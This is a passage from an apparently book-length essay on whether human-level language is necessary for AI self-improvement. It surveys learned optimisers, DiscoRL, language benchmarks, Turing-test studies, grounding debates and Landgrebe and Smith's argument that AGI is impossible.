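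These objections were serious, and Cheng and colleagues ran new experiments for a later version of their paper. They used the trained model Google had released in 2024, ran about ten times as many data-collecting programs as before and allowed twice the recommended training. Annealing still got the better score in six of nine cases, although AlphaChip's layouts had better signal timing in six of nine. On large designs, human experts produced better chips in five of six cases. To lay out one processor, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours and annealing about 900. The results suggest AlphaChip was not clearly better than older methods on public designs. They don't show how well it did on Google's own chips, because the data and code behind the Nature paper were still not fully public in November 2025.

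Results on the same processor show a problem with the score. In one version of the test, annealing had the best score of the six methods but the worst signal timing, while the human experts had the worst score and the best timing. A program that optimized this score further could therefore have produced a worse chip. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that layout quality also depends on factors such as power delivery, and favours learning the score from experts' layouts. A machine could then acquire some human knowledge without reading text, contrary to the strictest form of the knowledge argument, but people would still have to make the layouts.

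Any loop through hardware is also slow, because engineers have to finish the design, a factory has to make the chips and someone has to install them before the next round can benefit. Faster chips speed up every other method too, so they give a layout program no particular advantage over the people who design layouts.

### A learning rule discovered from games

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding it for good results. An update rule determines how the agent changes after each experience. People normally write this rule, but in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had a computer find one using simple practice environments. The rule then worked reasonably well on Atari video games.

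The 2025 Nature paper on DiscoRL took this approach much further. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain on the project's page, *disco rl*, that the update rule is itself a neural network, which starts with random settings. Many agents use the same rule to learn different games. The discovery process then estimates how to change the rule so that the agents would score higher, makes the change and repeats. When discovery ends, the researchers stop changing the rule and use it to train new agents.

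Oh and colleagues found one rule using 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, using 103 environments. They report that their rules beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including games not used to discover the rules. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes Disco103 as matching or surpassing human-designed rules on three families of games. According to Gaspard's *GREMLIN* (2026), finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores.

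Disco103 did less well in Gaspard's own test, which compared it on six games with DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015. Disco103 scored higher on two, including Qbert, where it averaged 874 points to DQN's 409. DQN scored higher on the other four, including LunarLander, where it scored 188 to Disco103's 94. Gaspard used small agents that received a few numbers instead of the screen image, and he trained them for much less time than DiscoRL's researchers trained theirs. His test therefore doesn't contradict their results, but it suggests the discovered rule's advantage depends on the conditions.

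Disco103 is better at training agents to play games, which is closer to self-improvement than playing games well. But the rule does not improve the process that produced it. People designed that process and supplied the games and rewards. Oh and colleagues found that the rules got better as the number, variety and difficulty of the environments increased, so further progress may depend on new games.

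Gaspard used a computer to generate games from random neural networks, selected sixteen and trained a new update rule on them. The rule did better on all 26 test games than it had before training. Six of these were ordinary games designed by humans, so what it had learned from random games carried over. But it did worse than DQN on all six.

This 2026 result weakens the idea that people must design every practice task, but it is one small experiment with a single discovery run. Gaspard chose the sixteen games by checking whether a close relative of DQN could learn to play them well, so the selection still depended on a human-designed method. Although the discovery cycle contained no language, the research still involved it, because Gaspard used generative AI tools to help write the software and run the experiments.

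### Optimisers that train optimisers

Research on learned optimisers provides the clearest test of whether improvement compounds. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a neural network's settings during training. People designed the common ones, but a small neural network can also learn to make the adjustments. That network needs training too, so researchers can test whether one learned optimiser can train the next.

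*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reported that a learned optimiser could train new ones from scratch. The researchers compared this to a compiler translating its own source code into machine code. *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021) used no hand-designed optimisers. It started with a population of random optimisers, which trained themselves while an outer procedure selected among them by performance. Progress was slow at first but sped up as the optimisers got better at training themselves.

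This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, because each gain made the optimisers better at producing the next one. It involved no language, and it is stronger evidence against the start reading than Eurisko, whose results depended partly on Lenat's steering.

A defender of the start reading might object that these optimisers are too narrow to count, and that people wrote the selection procedure and chose the tasks. But the start reading rules out even a small recursive step by a narrow system without language. A defender who instead requires a system that can do AI research in general is making a different claim, much closer to the sustain reading.

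*VeLO* (2022) describes a later, more ambitious learned optimiser, which its developers used to train other learned optimisers, including another version of itself. It beat the standard methods in some cases, but the optimisers it trained tended to become unstable. The developers concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach". They thought this was because training an optimiser was too different from the tasks on which VeLO had learned.

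A program can improve greatly without becoming much better at improving itself, because the cycle rewards it for doing well on its practice tasks, and building its successor may be a different kind of task. People could add optimiser training to the practice tasks, as the 2021 experiment in effect did, so VeLO's failure doesn't show that a later attempt must fail.

### Whether language was the missing part

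The language-free optimisers refute the claim that recursive self-improvement needs human-level language to start, but not the claim that it needs such language to continue. None of these programs kept improving its own ability to improve across an open-ended range of tasks.

These programs' limits are not direct evidence for the sustain reading either. VeLO became unstable on an unfamiliar task, and nothing suggests that reading English would have prevented this. AlphaDev had already found the shortest way to sort three items, so language could not have helped it find a shorter one. These limits also don't confirm Jilk's reason for expecting software-only improvement to stall, since neither program had simply run out of computing power.

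Language may matter more to what happened once a search reached its limit. People then looked for a new problem, a better score, a wider range of candidates or more suitable practice tasks. They made those choices after reading other researchers' work and discussing what had gone wrong. A machine continuing alone would need some way to make them too. The history shows only that people used language to do this, though defenders of the sustain reading can argue that it requires language. Random games and experts' layouts can supply tasks or scores without words, but neither has yet led to sustained self-improvement.

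Researchers have also used language models to propose code in this cycle, as in DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Their success would show that language is useful, but not that it is necessary. To measure how much it adds, researchers would have to compare systems with and without it on the same problems with the same computing budget. Goldie, Wang and colleagues wrote in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) that there had been a severe lack of comparison between approaches to learning such algorithms.

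A language-free system would refute the sustain reading if it kept finding new problems worth solving and its solutions kept making later rounds more productive. A modest first step towards testing this would be to extend Gaspard's experiment by supplying new random games, instead of repeating the same sixteen, and see whether the learning rule keeps improving. With only one run, Gaspard could not tell whether his rule would outperform DQN with more training or more varied games, or level off below it.

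## 2018 to 2025: language models reach human level on tests

While some researchers searched for better algorithms without using words, others trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Between 2019 and 2025, these networks reached or approached the human score on one language test after another. If the scores measure what they seem to measure, machines now have human-level language, and nobody can be reassured by the thought that they lack it. But no single test covers all of language, so the date when machines reached human level depends on which test one trusts.

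### How developers train a language model

A language model starts as a neural network whose settings, often billions of numbers, are random. Developers give it a passage of text, and it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The training program then scores the guess:

penalty = −log₂ P(the word that really came next)

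A model gets a penalty of 1 if it gave the right word a 50% chance, and about 6.6 if it gave that word only a 1% chance. The program then changes the settings very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to more text. In an OECD chapter, the computer scientist Yvette Graham writes that OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on half a trillion words or tokens from web pages and books.

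Training favours settings that capture grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, because these can all improve the network's guesses. Nobody gives the network a grammar or a list of facts. For example, if the text runs "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too", a network that has learned something about containers will give "small" a higher probability than "large", and its penalty will be lower. A language model avoids Lenat's chicken-and-egg problem because it starts with terrible guesses and improves at language and knowledge together.

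This stage is called pretraining. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on a much smaller set of examples of one task. Around 2019 the task was often a single language test. For chatbots, developers use examples of instructions and good answers, then people's ratings of the model's own answers, and more recently problems whose answers a computer can check. These later stages give the model information about whether its answers succeeded, which plain text does not.

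### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, released in 2018, averaged a system's scores on nine tasks. A system had to decide, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a film review was favourable, or whether one sentence followed from another. For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired non-experts online and gave them brief instructions and 20 examples for each task. These people averaged 87.1. The top score by a system rose from 70.0 at GLUE's launch to 83.9 by 24 May 2019, when people were still ahead on six of the nine tasks.

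The human lead lasted about six more weeks. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports a machine score of 88.4 by early July. It also reports large gaps between machines and people that the average did not show. On a separate set of sentences that experts wrote to test particular features of language, such as double negatives, the best system scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

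Wang and colleagues therefore built a harder benchmark, SuperGLUE, with eight tasks. In one, a system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses whether the cause was the sun rising or someone cutting the grass. In another, it decides whether "board" means the same thing in "room and board" as in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. The human baseline was 89.8. Systems from Google and Microsoft passed it in the first week of January 2021, and Microsoft's scored 90.3.

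That margin is too small for the test to measure reliably. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) explains that the human scores on SuperGLUE are unreliable, and that some are based on only 100 questions, each decided by a majority vote of five paid workers. On 100 questions, people whose true score is 90% could easily get anything from 84% to 96%. If all eight tasks had used samples that small, the average would still be uncertain by about two points, four times the margin. The voting may also have raised the human scores above what one person would get. Five workers who are each right 80% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, are right 94% of the time as a group. On the other hand, the workers had little training and little reason to try hard, which may have lowered their scores.

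A more important limit for the knowledge argument is that SuperGLUE excludes tasks that need specialist knowledge. Its designers wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do, so they left out material such as scientific papers, which a self-improving AI would need to read. The 2021 result shows that machines could answer short questions about everyday passages, but it gives almost no evidence about whether they could learn from a paper on neural networks.

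Graham's survey of the field in 2021 and 2022 gave a lower estimate of machines' language ability than the leaderboards did. She judged that machines generally understood language better than a person with weak reading and listening skills. But she thought the best systems were unlikely to beat an average reader at working out which words in a real document refer to the same thing.

### The Winograd schemas

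Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as an improvement on the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ only in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. Etzioni's trophy puzzle comes from the best-known pair, whose other sentence has "small" in place of "large". A crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" picks the same noun in both sentences, so it is right about only one of them and scores 50%, the same as guessing.

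*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), written in part by people who built and promoted the test, recounts its history. At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In 2018 one system scored 57.1%, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Kocijan's system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November with a model fine-tuned on many similar puzzles. Wang and colleagues put human accuracy on one version of the test at about 96%, so the best of these 2019 systems was close to human accuracy but still below it.

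About three months later, Etzioni's article cited Alexa's failure on the same trophy puzzle as a sign that dangerous AI was far off. Part of the team behind the 90.1% result worked at Etzioni's institute. A consumer product can lag well behind the best research system, so its failures are poor evidence that a threshold is still unmet.

Kocijan and colleagues do not think that programs showed common sense by beating the test. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in a 2011 email that people would find clever brute-force methods for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding. Another colleague predicted that a smart graduate student would beat the test, and Kocijan later did so as a graduate student. The test's designers had wanted to exclude puzzles that a program could solve from word associations alone, such as one about a fast racing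 car and a slow school bus. But they could not specify precisely which puzzles those were, especially for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

### Turing tests with language models

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, have run the best-known modern Turing tests. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they let members of the public chat online with either a person or a machine. Their best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people.

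In 2025 they released results for the three-party game that Turing had described, and a peer-reviewed version followed in 2026. An interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The researchers ran the test with 126 students and, separately, with 158 people recruited online. Some models received only a basic explanation of the game, while others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. They later repeated the test with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. The win rates below are the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person. They come from UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* and Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged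 to be more human than actual humans*.

| System | Persona | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | no | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | no | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | not tested |

A perfect imitation of a person would win half the time. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, so interrogators did notice some difference between the two conversations, but mistook it for a sign of humanity. *Who are you?* (2026) rightly treats Turing's figure of at most 70% correct identifications by about 2000 as a forecast, not as the pass mark. Even when GPT-4.5 played without a persona, interrogators were right in only 64% of games, so the forecast came true about 25 years late.

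These numbers don't track language ability closely, though. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which mostly turns people's own words back into questions, and nobody thinks the two understand English equally well. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when it was given a persona, although its command of English hadn't changed. Interrogators mainly made small talk, and they tended to trust a partner who made typos or didn't know things. Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that a machine can fail the test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Being too polite seems to be one such reason.

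Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that nobody had followed Turing's instructions properly. They removed the time limit and, as a benchmark, also ran his original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators identified the man and the woman correctly in only 16 of 37 games, but they spotted the machine in 36 of 37. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes. Their evidence is weak, because the length of a game had no significant effect on accuracy in their own data, and LLaMA did equally well in five minutes and in fifteen. They also used an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, and told it to answer in formal language, nearly the opposite of the persona that worked in earlier tests.

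A Finnish experiment addresses two of the objections. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for passing as human instead of inventing a persona for it. They expected it to fail, because there is much less Finnish than English to learn from and spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the judges could still be able to tell about two times in three, so the result doesn't establish that the model was indistinguishable from a human. But it makes it hard to argue that a model can fool people only in a short English chat, using a character supplied by psychologists. The judges did worst when they relied on slang, which they wrongly took as proof of a human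 author.

Results from group chats were more mixed. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into anonymous rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked whether judges fail to tell AI text from human text because the texts are alike or because people miss the differences. They collected short answers to questions about stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, then showed judges one human answer and one AI answer. More than 3,800 people took part. When asked to pick the human answer, judges had a sensitivity of 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5, where zero means guessing. GPT-5 scored 2.01 when judging its own answers. Simple statistics such as length, typos and punctuation separated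 GPT-5's answers from human ones about 92% of the time.

Human and machine text still differ, but people are losing the ability to tell them apart. Punctuation can reveal that a machine wrote a text without showing that the machine misunderstood the story. The difference is useful for detecting bots but has little bearing on whether a machine can learn what humans know by reading.

### What a high score leaves out

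Examiners can give people short tests because human abilities tend to go together. An adult who can explain the trophy sentence can usually also follow a recipe and notice when a story contradicts itself. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we can't assume the same of machines, which can combine superhuman performance in one area with bizarre errors in another. On their view, neither a high score on one kind of task nor a silly mistake shows whether a machine has real ability at other kinds of task.

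The same problem affects whole benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises the use of GLUE and SuperGLUE as measures of general language understanding, when each was a particular collection of English-language tasks.

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have proposed a more useful division. Formal competence is knowledge of the language, such as which words go together and how to build a sentence. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, and a sense of what the other person is thinking. The sentence "I poured the water into the sieve and carried it home" is grammatical, but it ignores the fact that water runs through a sieve. When they assessed language models in the early 2020s, they found formal competence close to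 the human level and functional competence patchy.

Adult human-level language includes both formal and functional competence. Language models had probably reached human level in formal English competence by about 2020. No date is defensible for functional competence, because it has no clear boundary. It includes following an argument in a physics paper, for example, and how well a machine does that depends on how much physics it can do.

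### Whether text alone can give words a meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however well it scores. They call the marks on the page "form". Meaning, for them, is the link between an expression and what the speaker wants to get across, which usually concerns something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs:

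M ⊆ E × I

where E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents. To understand an expression is to get from it to the right intent. A model trained on text sees only E, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of E reveals the other half of each pair.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it can't give a useful answer.

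The logic is sound for the case described, but real language models differ from the octopus in two ways. First, they are trained on far more text than two people's chat, including a good deal about bears and sticks, so they can often give the useful answer. Bender and Koller can reply that this is still imitation and will fail in situations the text doesn't cover. The second difference, which is harder for them to answer, is fine-tuning on people's ratings. This gives a model information about intents, because the ratings reflect whether its words did what someone wanted. Bender and Koller restricted their argument to training on form, and few of the models in use since 2022 have been trained only on form.

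There is a good case that current models meet much of Jilk's more specific requirement, that words be joined to experience. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers that changes with context, so "bank" near "river" has a different list from "bank" near "mortgage", and related words have similar lists. These representations are graded, overlapping and context-dependent, as Jilk asked. Multimodal models, which train on pictures or sound as well as text, also connect words to perception. In 2021 OpenAI researchers examined a network trained on captioned pictures and found a neuron that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. This network seemed to have something more like a concept than the image networks of 2017, which Jilk had criticized for going only from picture to label.

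The case against starts with the same network, which classified an apple as an iPod when the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Jilk also thinks that people build semantic contents by moving and acting, which a model trained on a billion photographs has never done. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier Turing test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. Adding pictures may also help less than it seems to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that a picture enters the network as numbers, just as a word does, and argues that grounding depends on whether the system's internal states have the function of tracking things in the world.

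For the improvement claim, it probably makes more sense to ask about grounding subject by subject, though both sides tend to treat it as something a system has or lacks as a whole. Many words in AI research refer to things inside a computer. A model that writes a training program, runs it and reads that the error went down has worked directly with what "error" refers to, much as a cook works with salt. The same model might have no such contact with copper ore or soldering.

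The dispute also matters less to safety than it first appears. If Bender and Koller are right that the models do not understand anything, but such a model could still use research papers to build a better model, then Jilk's faculty would not be necessary. If the model does have the faculty, Jilk's condition is met. The condition would offer protection only if a model lacked grounding and failed at the research for that reason.

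### Thought without language in people

A different kind of evidence comes from people who have lost language. Severe strokes can cause global aphasia, which takes away most of a person's ability to speak, read and follow sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues have brought together studies showing that some people with global aphasia can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, play chess and work out what someone else believes. Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men who could no longer tell from a sentence like "Mary hit John" who had hit whom. All three could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve both correctly, and they could also do sums with brackets.

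Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. The areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little when someone does sums or logic puzzles. In a 2020 experiment that Fedorenko helped run, reading computer code also relied mainly on other areas.

This is good evidence against the view that thought requires language, and it weakens Good's suggestion that scientific imagination may depend on it. If people can reason without language, a machine may be able to as well. But all these patients had used language for decades before their strokes, so their cases show that an adult mind can keep reasoning after losing language and leave open whether a mind could develop that reasoning without ever having had it.

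The knowledge argument is unaffected, because it concerns where knowledge comes from. An engineer with global aphasia might still be able to repair a pump, but she couldn't learn from a journal what another laboratory had discovered last month. Unless someone showed her, she would have to discover it again. Jilk argues that a machine without language would be in the same position.

### The unexpected order

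Yudkowsky had suggested in 2002 that real conversation might come late in an AI's development. In the transcript of his late 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, a year after GPT-3, he describes GPT-3 as thinking in a shallow way, below the human level, and compares its fluent sentences about economics to a calculator's arithmetic. He allowed that a later model might hold its own against an economics professor by paraphrasing arguments it had read, and thought this still wouldn't enable it to do science. But he said it would be "quite weird" if AGIs could converse like people and run companies for a long time while remaining poor at science.

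Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later wrote that neither of them had predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science. He said this changed some of their views about AI. But Yudkowsky credited Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3, with something like an advance prediction.

Language models became fluent before they had an adult's general abilities, which is awkward for the idea that language is AI-complete. If conversing like an adult requires an adult's general intelligence, fluent models should have been able to do roughly what adults can do, including science, given training. One response is to drop the idea and conclude that much of language was easier than people thought. The other is to say that the models had not mastered language, because short questions and five minutes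 of small talk test so little of it.

The second response is defensible and is consistent with what the tests left out. But if "human-level language" means being able to discuss any subject as well as someone who knows it, a machine has it only once it can reason about every subject, and the improvement claim comes close to saying that general intelligence requires general intelligence. Language in that sense would also be no use as a warning, because it would arrive at about the same time as the danger. The claim is informative only if language means something that testers can detect earlier, and machines have language by most definitions of that kind.

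Machines reached human level on GLUE in 2019 and on SuperGLUE in 2021, and no intelligence explosion followed within months. Language ability of that kind is therefore not sufficient for an explosion, and its early arrival doesn't prove that one is close. Bensinger adds that it doesn't make AI safe either, since a machine can understand what people want without having that as its goal.

Under the risk claim, the more surprising it was that language models reached human level, the more it should raise an estimate of risk. Someone who had thought human-level language 40% likely should raise a 4% estimate of catastrophe to 10%, while someone who had thought it 90% likely should raise the same estimate only to about 4.4%. In practice the evidence came in pieces, such as a leaderboard score in one year and a chat experiment in another, and there was a good objection to each. Someone who waited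 for an undisputed result would still not have revised their estimate by late 2026.

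## 2022 to 2025: the argument that machines will never master language

Etzioni took comfort that machines had not yet mastered language. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think machines never will. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is mathematically impossible.

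The book's subtitle is *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, and people have used the book as reassurance. The University at Buffalo's press office, in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), recalled Elon Musk's prediction that AI would surpass people within five years and become "an immortal dictator", and answered that this would not happen, "not by 2025, not ever". Hawley (2022), in *WHiP-The Philosophers*, told philosophers who feared for their jobs that they had nothing to worry about if the book was right.

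Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) interprets the book as claiming that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI. That reading is correct. The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, quotes almost the same words from page 217 in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). Landgrebe and Smith's earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), argues only that language is necessary, and calls success in conversation "strong evidence" of AGI. Their argument that AGI is impossible needs only the claim that language is necessary. If a machine ever did master language, the claim that it is sufficient would force them to accept that AGI had arrived.

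### What counts as mastering conversation

Their standard is much higher than Turing's. In the 2019 paper, the machine has to hold a spoken conversation of any length, behave as a person would, and do more than answer questions. It has to see the other person, because a gesture or an expression can change what the words mean. The other person must be able to pursue their own aims without the extra effort people make when dealing with machines.

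Landgrebe and Smith give two main reasons why AGI would need this ability. The first is that people are the only clear example of general intelligence, and language separates them from other animals. They think definitions of intelligence that ignore people are too loose. Two AGI researchers, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons would meet this definition, because reproducing in a compost heap is a complex goal in a complex environment.

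Their second reason is practical. A robot that moves goods has to understand a shouted warning, a program that processes insurance claims has to understand the documents, and one that answers the phone has to talk. This explains why an employer would want AGI to have language, but it has little to do with danger, because a system that is very bad at processing insurance claims could still do a great deal of harm.

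### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for calm runs as follows:

1. AGI requires mastery of human conversation.
2. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running a mathematical model of it.
3. Conversation is the product of complex systems, namely people in a natural and social environment.
4. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to reproduce its behaviour.
5. So no computer will master conversation, and there will be no AGI.
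6. Without AGI there will be no superintelligence, and so no machines that take over.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. Its parts affect one another, and it has no fixed set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can model even an archaeum, a single-celled organism, because more than 100,000 biomolecules interact inside it.

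They think conversation has the same character. In one of their examples, Mary's remark in the seventh round of a conversation reminds Jack of one from the third. That reminds him of an experience Mary knows nothing about, and he answers with it in mind. His answer makes sense to him but seems to her unrelated to what she said. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no formula can connect each remark to those before it. They add that conversation varies as much as human life does, so there could never be enough examples to train a machine, and that much of what people mean goes unsaid, so nobody can record it.

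The example is less damaging than they suppose. Some older models used only the previous step, but a language model predicts each word from a long stretch of preceding text, so it can use the third remark in the seventh round. The model doesn't have access to Jack's private memory, but neither does Mary, and she can still carry on a conversation with him.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) restates the case for step 4 more formally, basing it on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The paper borrows an example of a process without this property from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler stakes everything on each toss of a coin. Heads multiplies the money by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. Across many gamblers the average grows by 5% a round, so if each starts with £100,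 the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000. But one head and one tail multiply a gambler's money by 0.9, so someone who gets 50 of each ends up with about 50 pence.

Machine learning also relies on averages. Training makes this quantity small:

average error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and the loss measures how far apart they are. A low average loss on past examples is a good guide to future performance only if future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps changing the distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results afterwards.

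Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but people have none in new situations either, and a machine without one may still do well. The coin game is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code reproduce it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith say the game is too simple to stand for real complex systems. Even if it is, non-ergodicity alone is not enough to establish step 4. They also need to show that conversation has too few stable patterns for a machine to learn from, which people can test.

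### Rapaport's objections

Rapaport's main complaint is that Landgrebe and Smith promise a proof in their book but don't give one. Hawley quotes their claim that a solution is impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and they offer the halting problem as an example of what they mean. Turing showed that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. He derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction, but go through the kinds of model that mathematicians have and argue that each one fails.

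Rapaport separates two meanings of "cannot". It could mean that no method known today can model complex systems, or that no method ever could. He thinks the book asserts the second but supports only the first, often in phrases such as "existing" mathematics or "known" models. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a new method would need a revolution greater than the invention of calculus. "We are not holding our breath," Smith told the University at Buffalo. They also cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about their own problems.

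Landgrebe and Smith come close to conceding the point in their 2026 paper. They write that they do not think a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once someone knows its equations and starting state. They claim that nobody can obtain these. For a brain, that would mean finding the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. This is a very good reason to doubt that anyone will simulate a brain particle by particle. But Landgrebe and Smith themselves now speak of "in-practice unobtainability", and this practical obstacle applies to only one route to AGI.

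Rapaport also asks why the model has to be so good. The book says self-driving cars must have the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, and Rapaport thinks the sensible comparison is the total number of serious accidents. Similarly, a machine needs only to come within the range of human ability, which includes people who miss puns and say the wrong thing in an emergency. He adds that every useful model leaves things out. For example, a balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would fly the balloon less well.

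Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ask for perfection, and say that nobody can produce the required model at any level of exactness. This is hard to reconcile with their other writing. In 2026 they accept that language models are partial models of a complex system and get syntax mostly right. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that a computer can at best partly emulate the human mind, as a forecast partly emulates the weather. But a forecast can get the details of a storm wrong and still give a ferry company good reason to cancel its sailings. Whether a partial emulation of conversation is good enough depends on its purpose and can't be decided by mathematics alone.

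### Doing what the brain does without modelling it

The book also claims that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. Rapaport replies that two systems can produce the same results by different methods, as two sorting programs can. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that "we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly". In Rapaport's view, Landgrebe and Smith rule out one method and wrongly conclude that none will work, as if proving that no ladder can reach the moon showed that nobody will get there.

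This objection defeats the claim about brains, but Landgrebe and Smith also argue that conversation itself is too variable to learn from examples, so a machine that copied only the outward behaviour would fail as well. Rapaport points out that this would rule out only learning from statistics, and that programmers might combine statistical learning with explicit rules for common sense. His reply did not rely on language models, which he thought did not really understand anything. Yet these models have turned out to be the most direct test of Landgrebe and Smith's second argument, because they learn from examples of language and not from a model of the brain.

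### What later models can do

In passages that Rapaport quotes, the first edition says that it is impossible "to even begin to collect" the data for training a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. It predicts that machines will answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question and fail to understand puns. The 2019 paper reports that the chatbots of the time gave bland answers and became less coherent as a conversation went on, and that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test. It also claims that a machine could not work out what "them" refers to in a sentence such as "They caught a lot of fish in the stream, but one of them died".

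The claim about pronouns was out of date almost immediately. The paper is dated 2 December 2019, and a program had scored 90.1% on the Winograd schemas the month before. The complaints about chatbots held up for longer, but by 2025 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell could describe ChatGPT as able to "converse in flawless natural language". Interrogators in the later Turing tests often mistook a language model for the human, including in games of 30 minutes or more in Finland. Developers did not need an example of every conversation to build these models, just as an adding circuit does not need a table of every sum.

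These results don't test everything Landgrebe and Smith ruled out. Their favourite example is the length of a pause, which can mean different things at a memorial dinner and a cocktail party, or may mean only that the other person is looking at his phone. The Turing tests used typed messages, so they show little about pauses, tone of voice or facial expressions. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer wrote in 2023 that language models had "taken down syntax", were mastering semantics, and might or might not go on to master pragmatics (the use of language in context).

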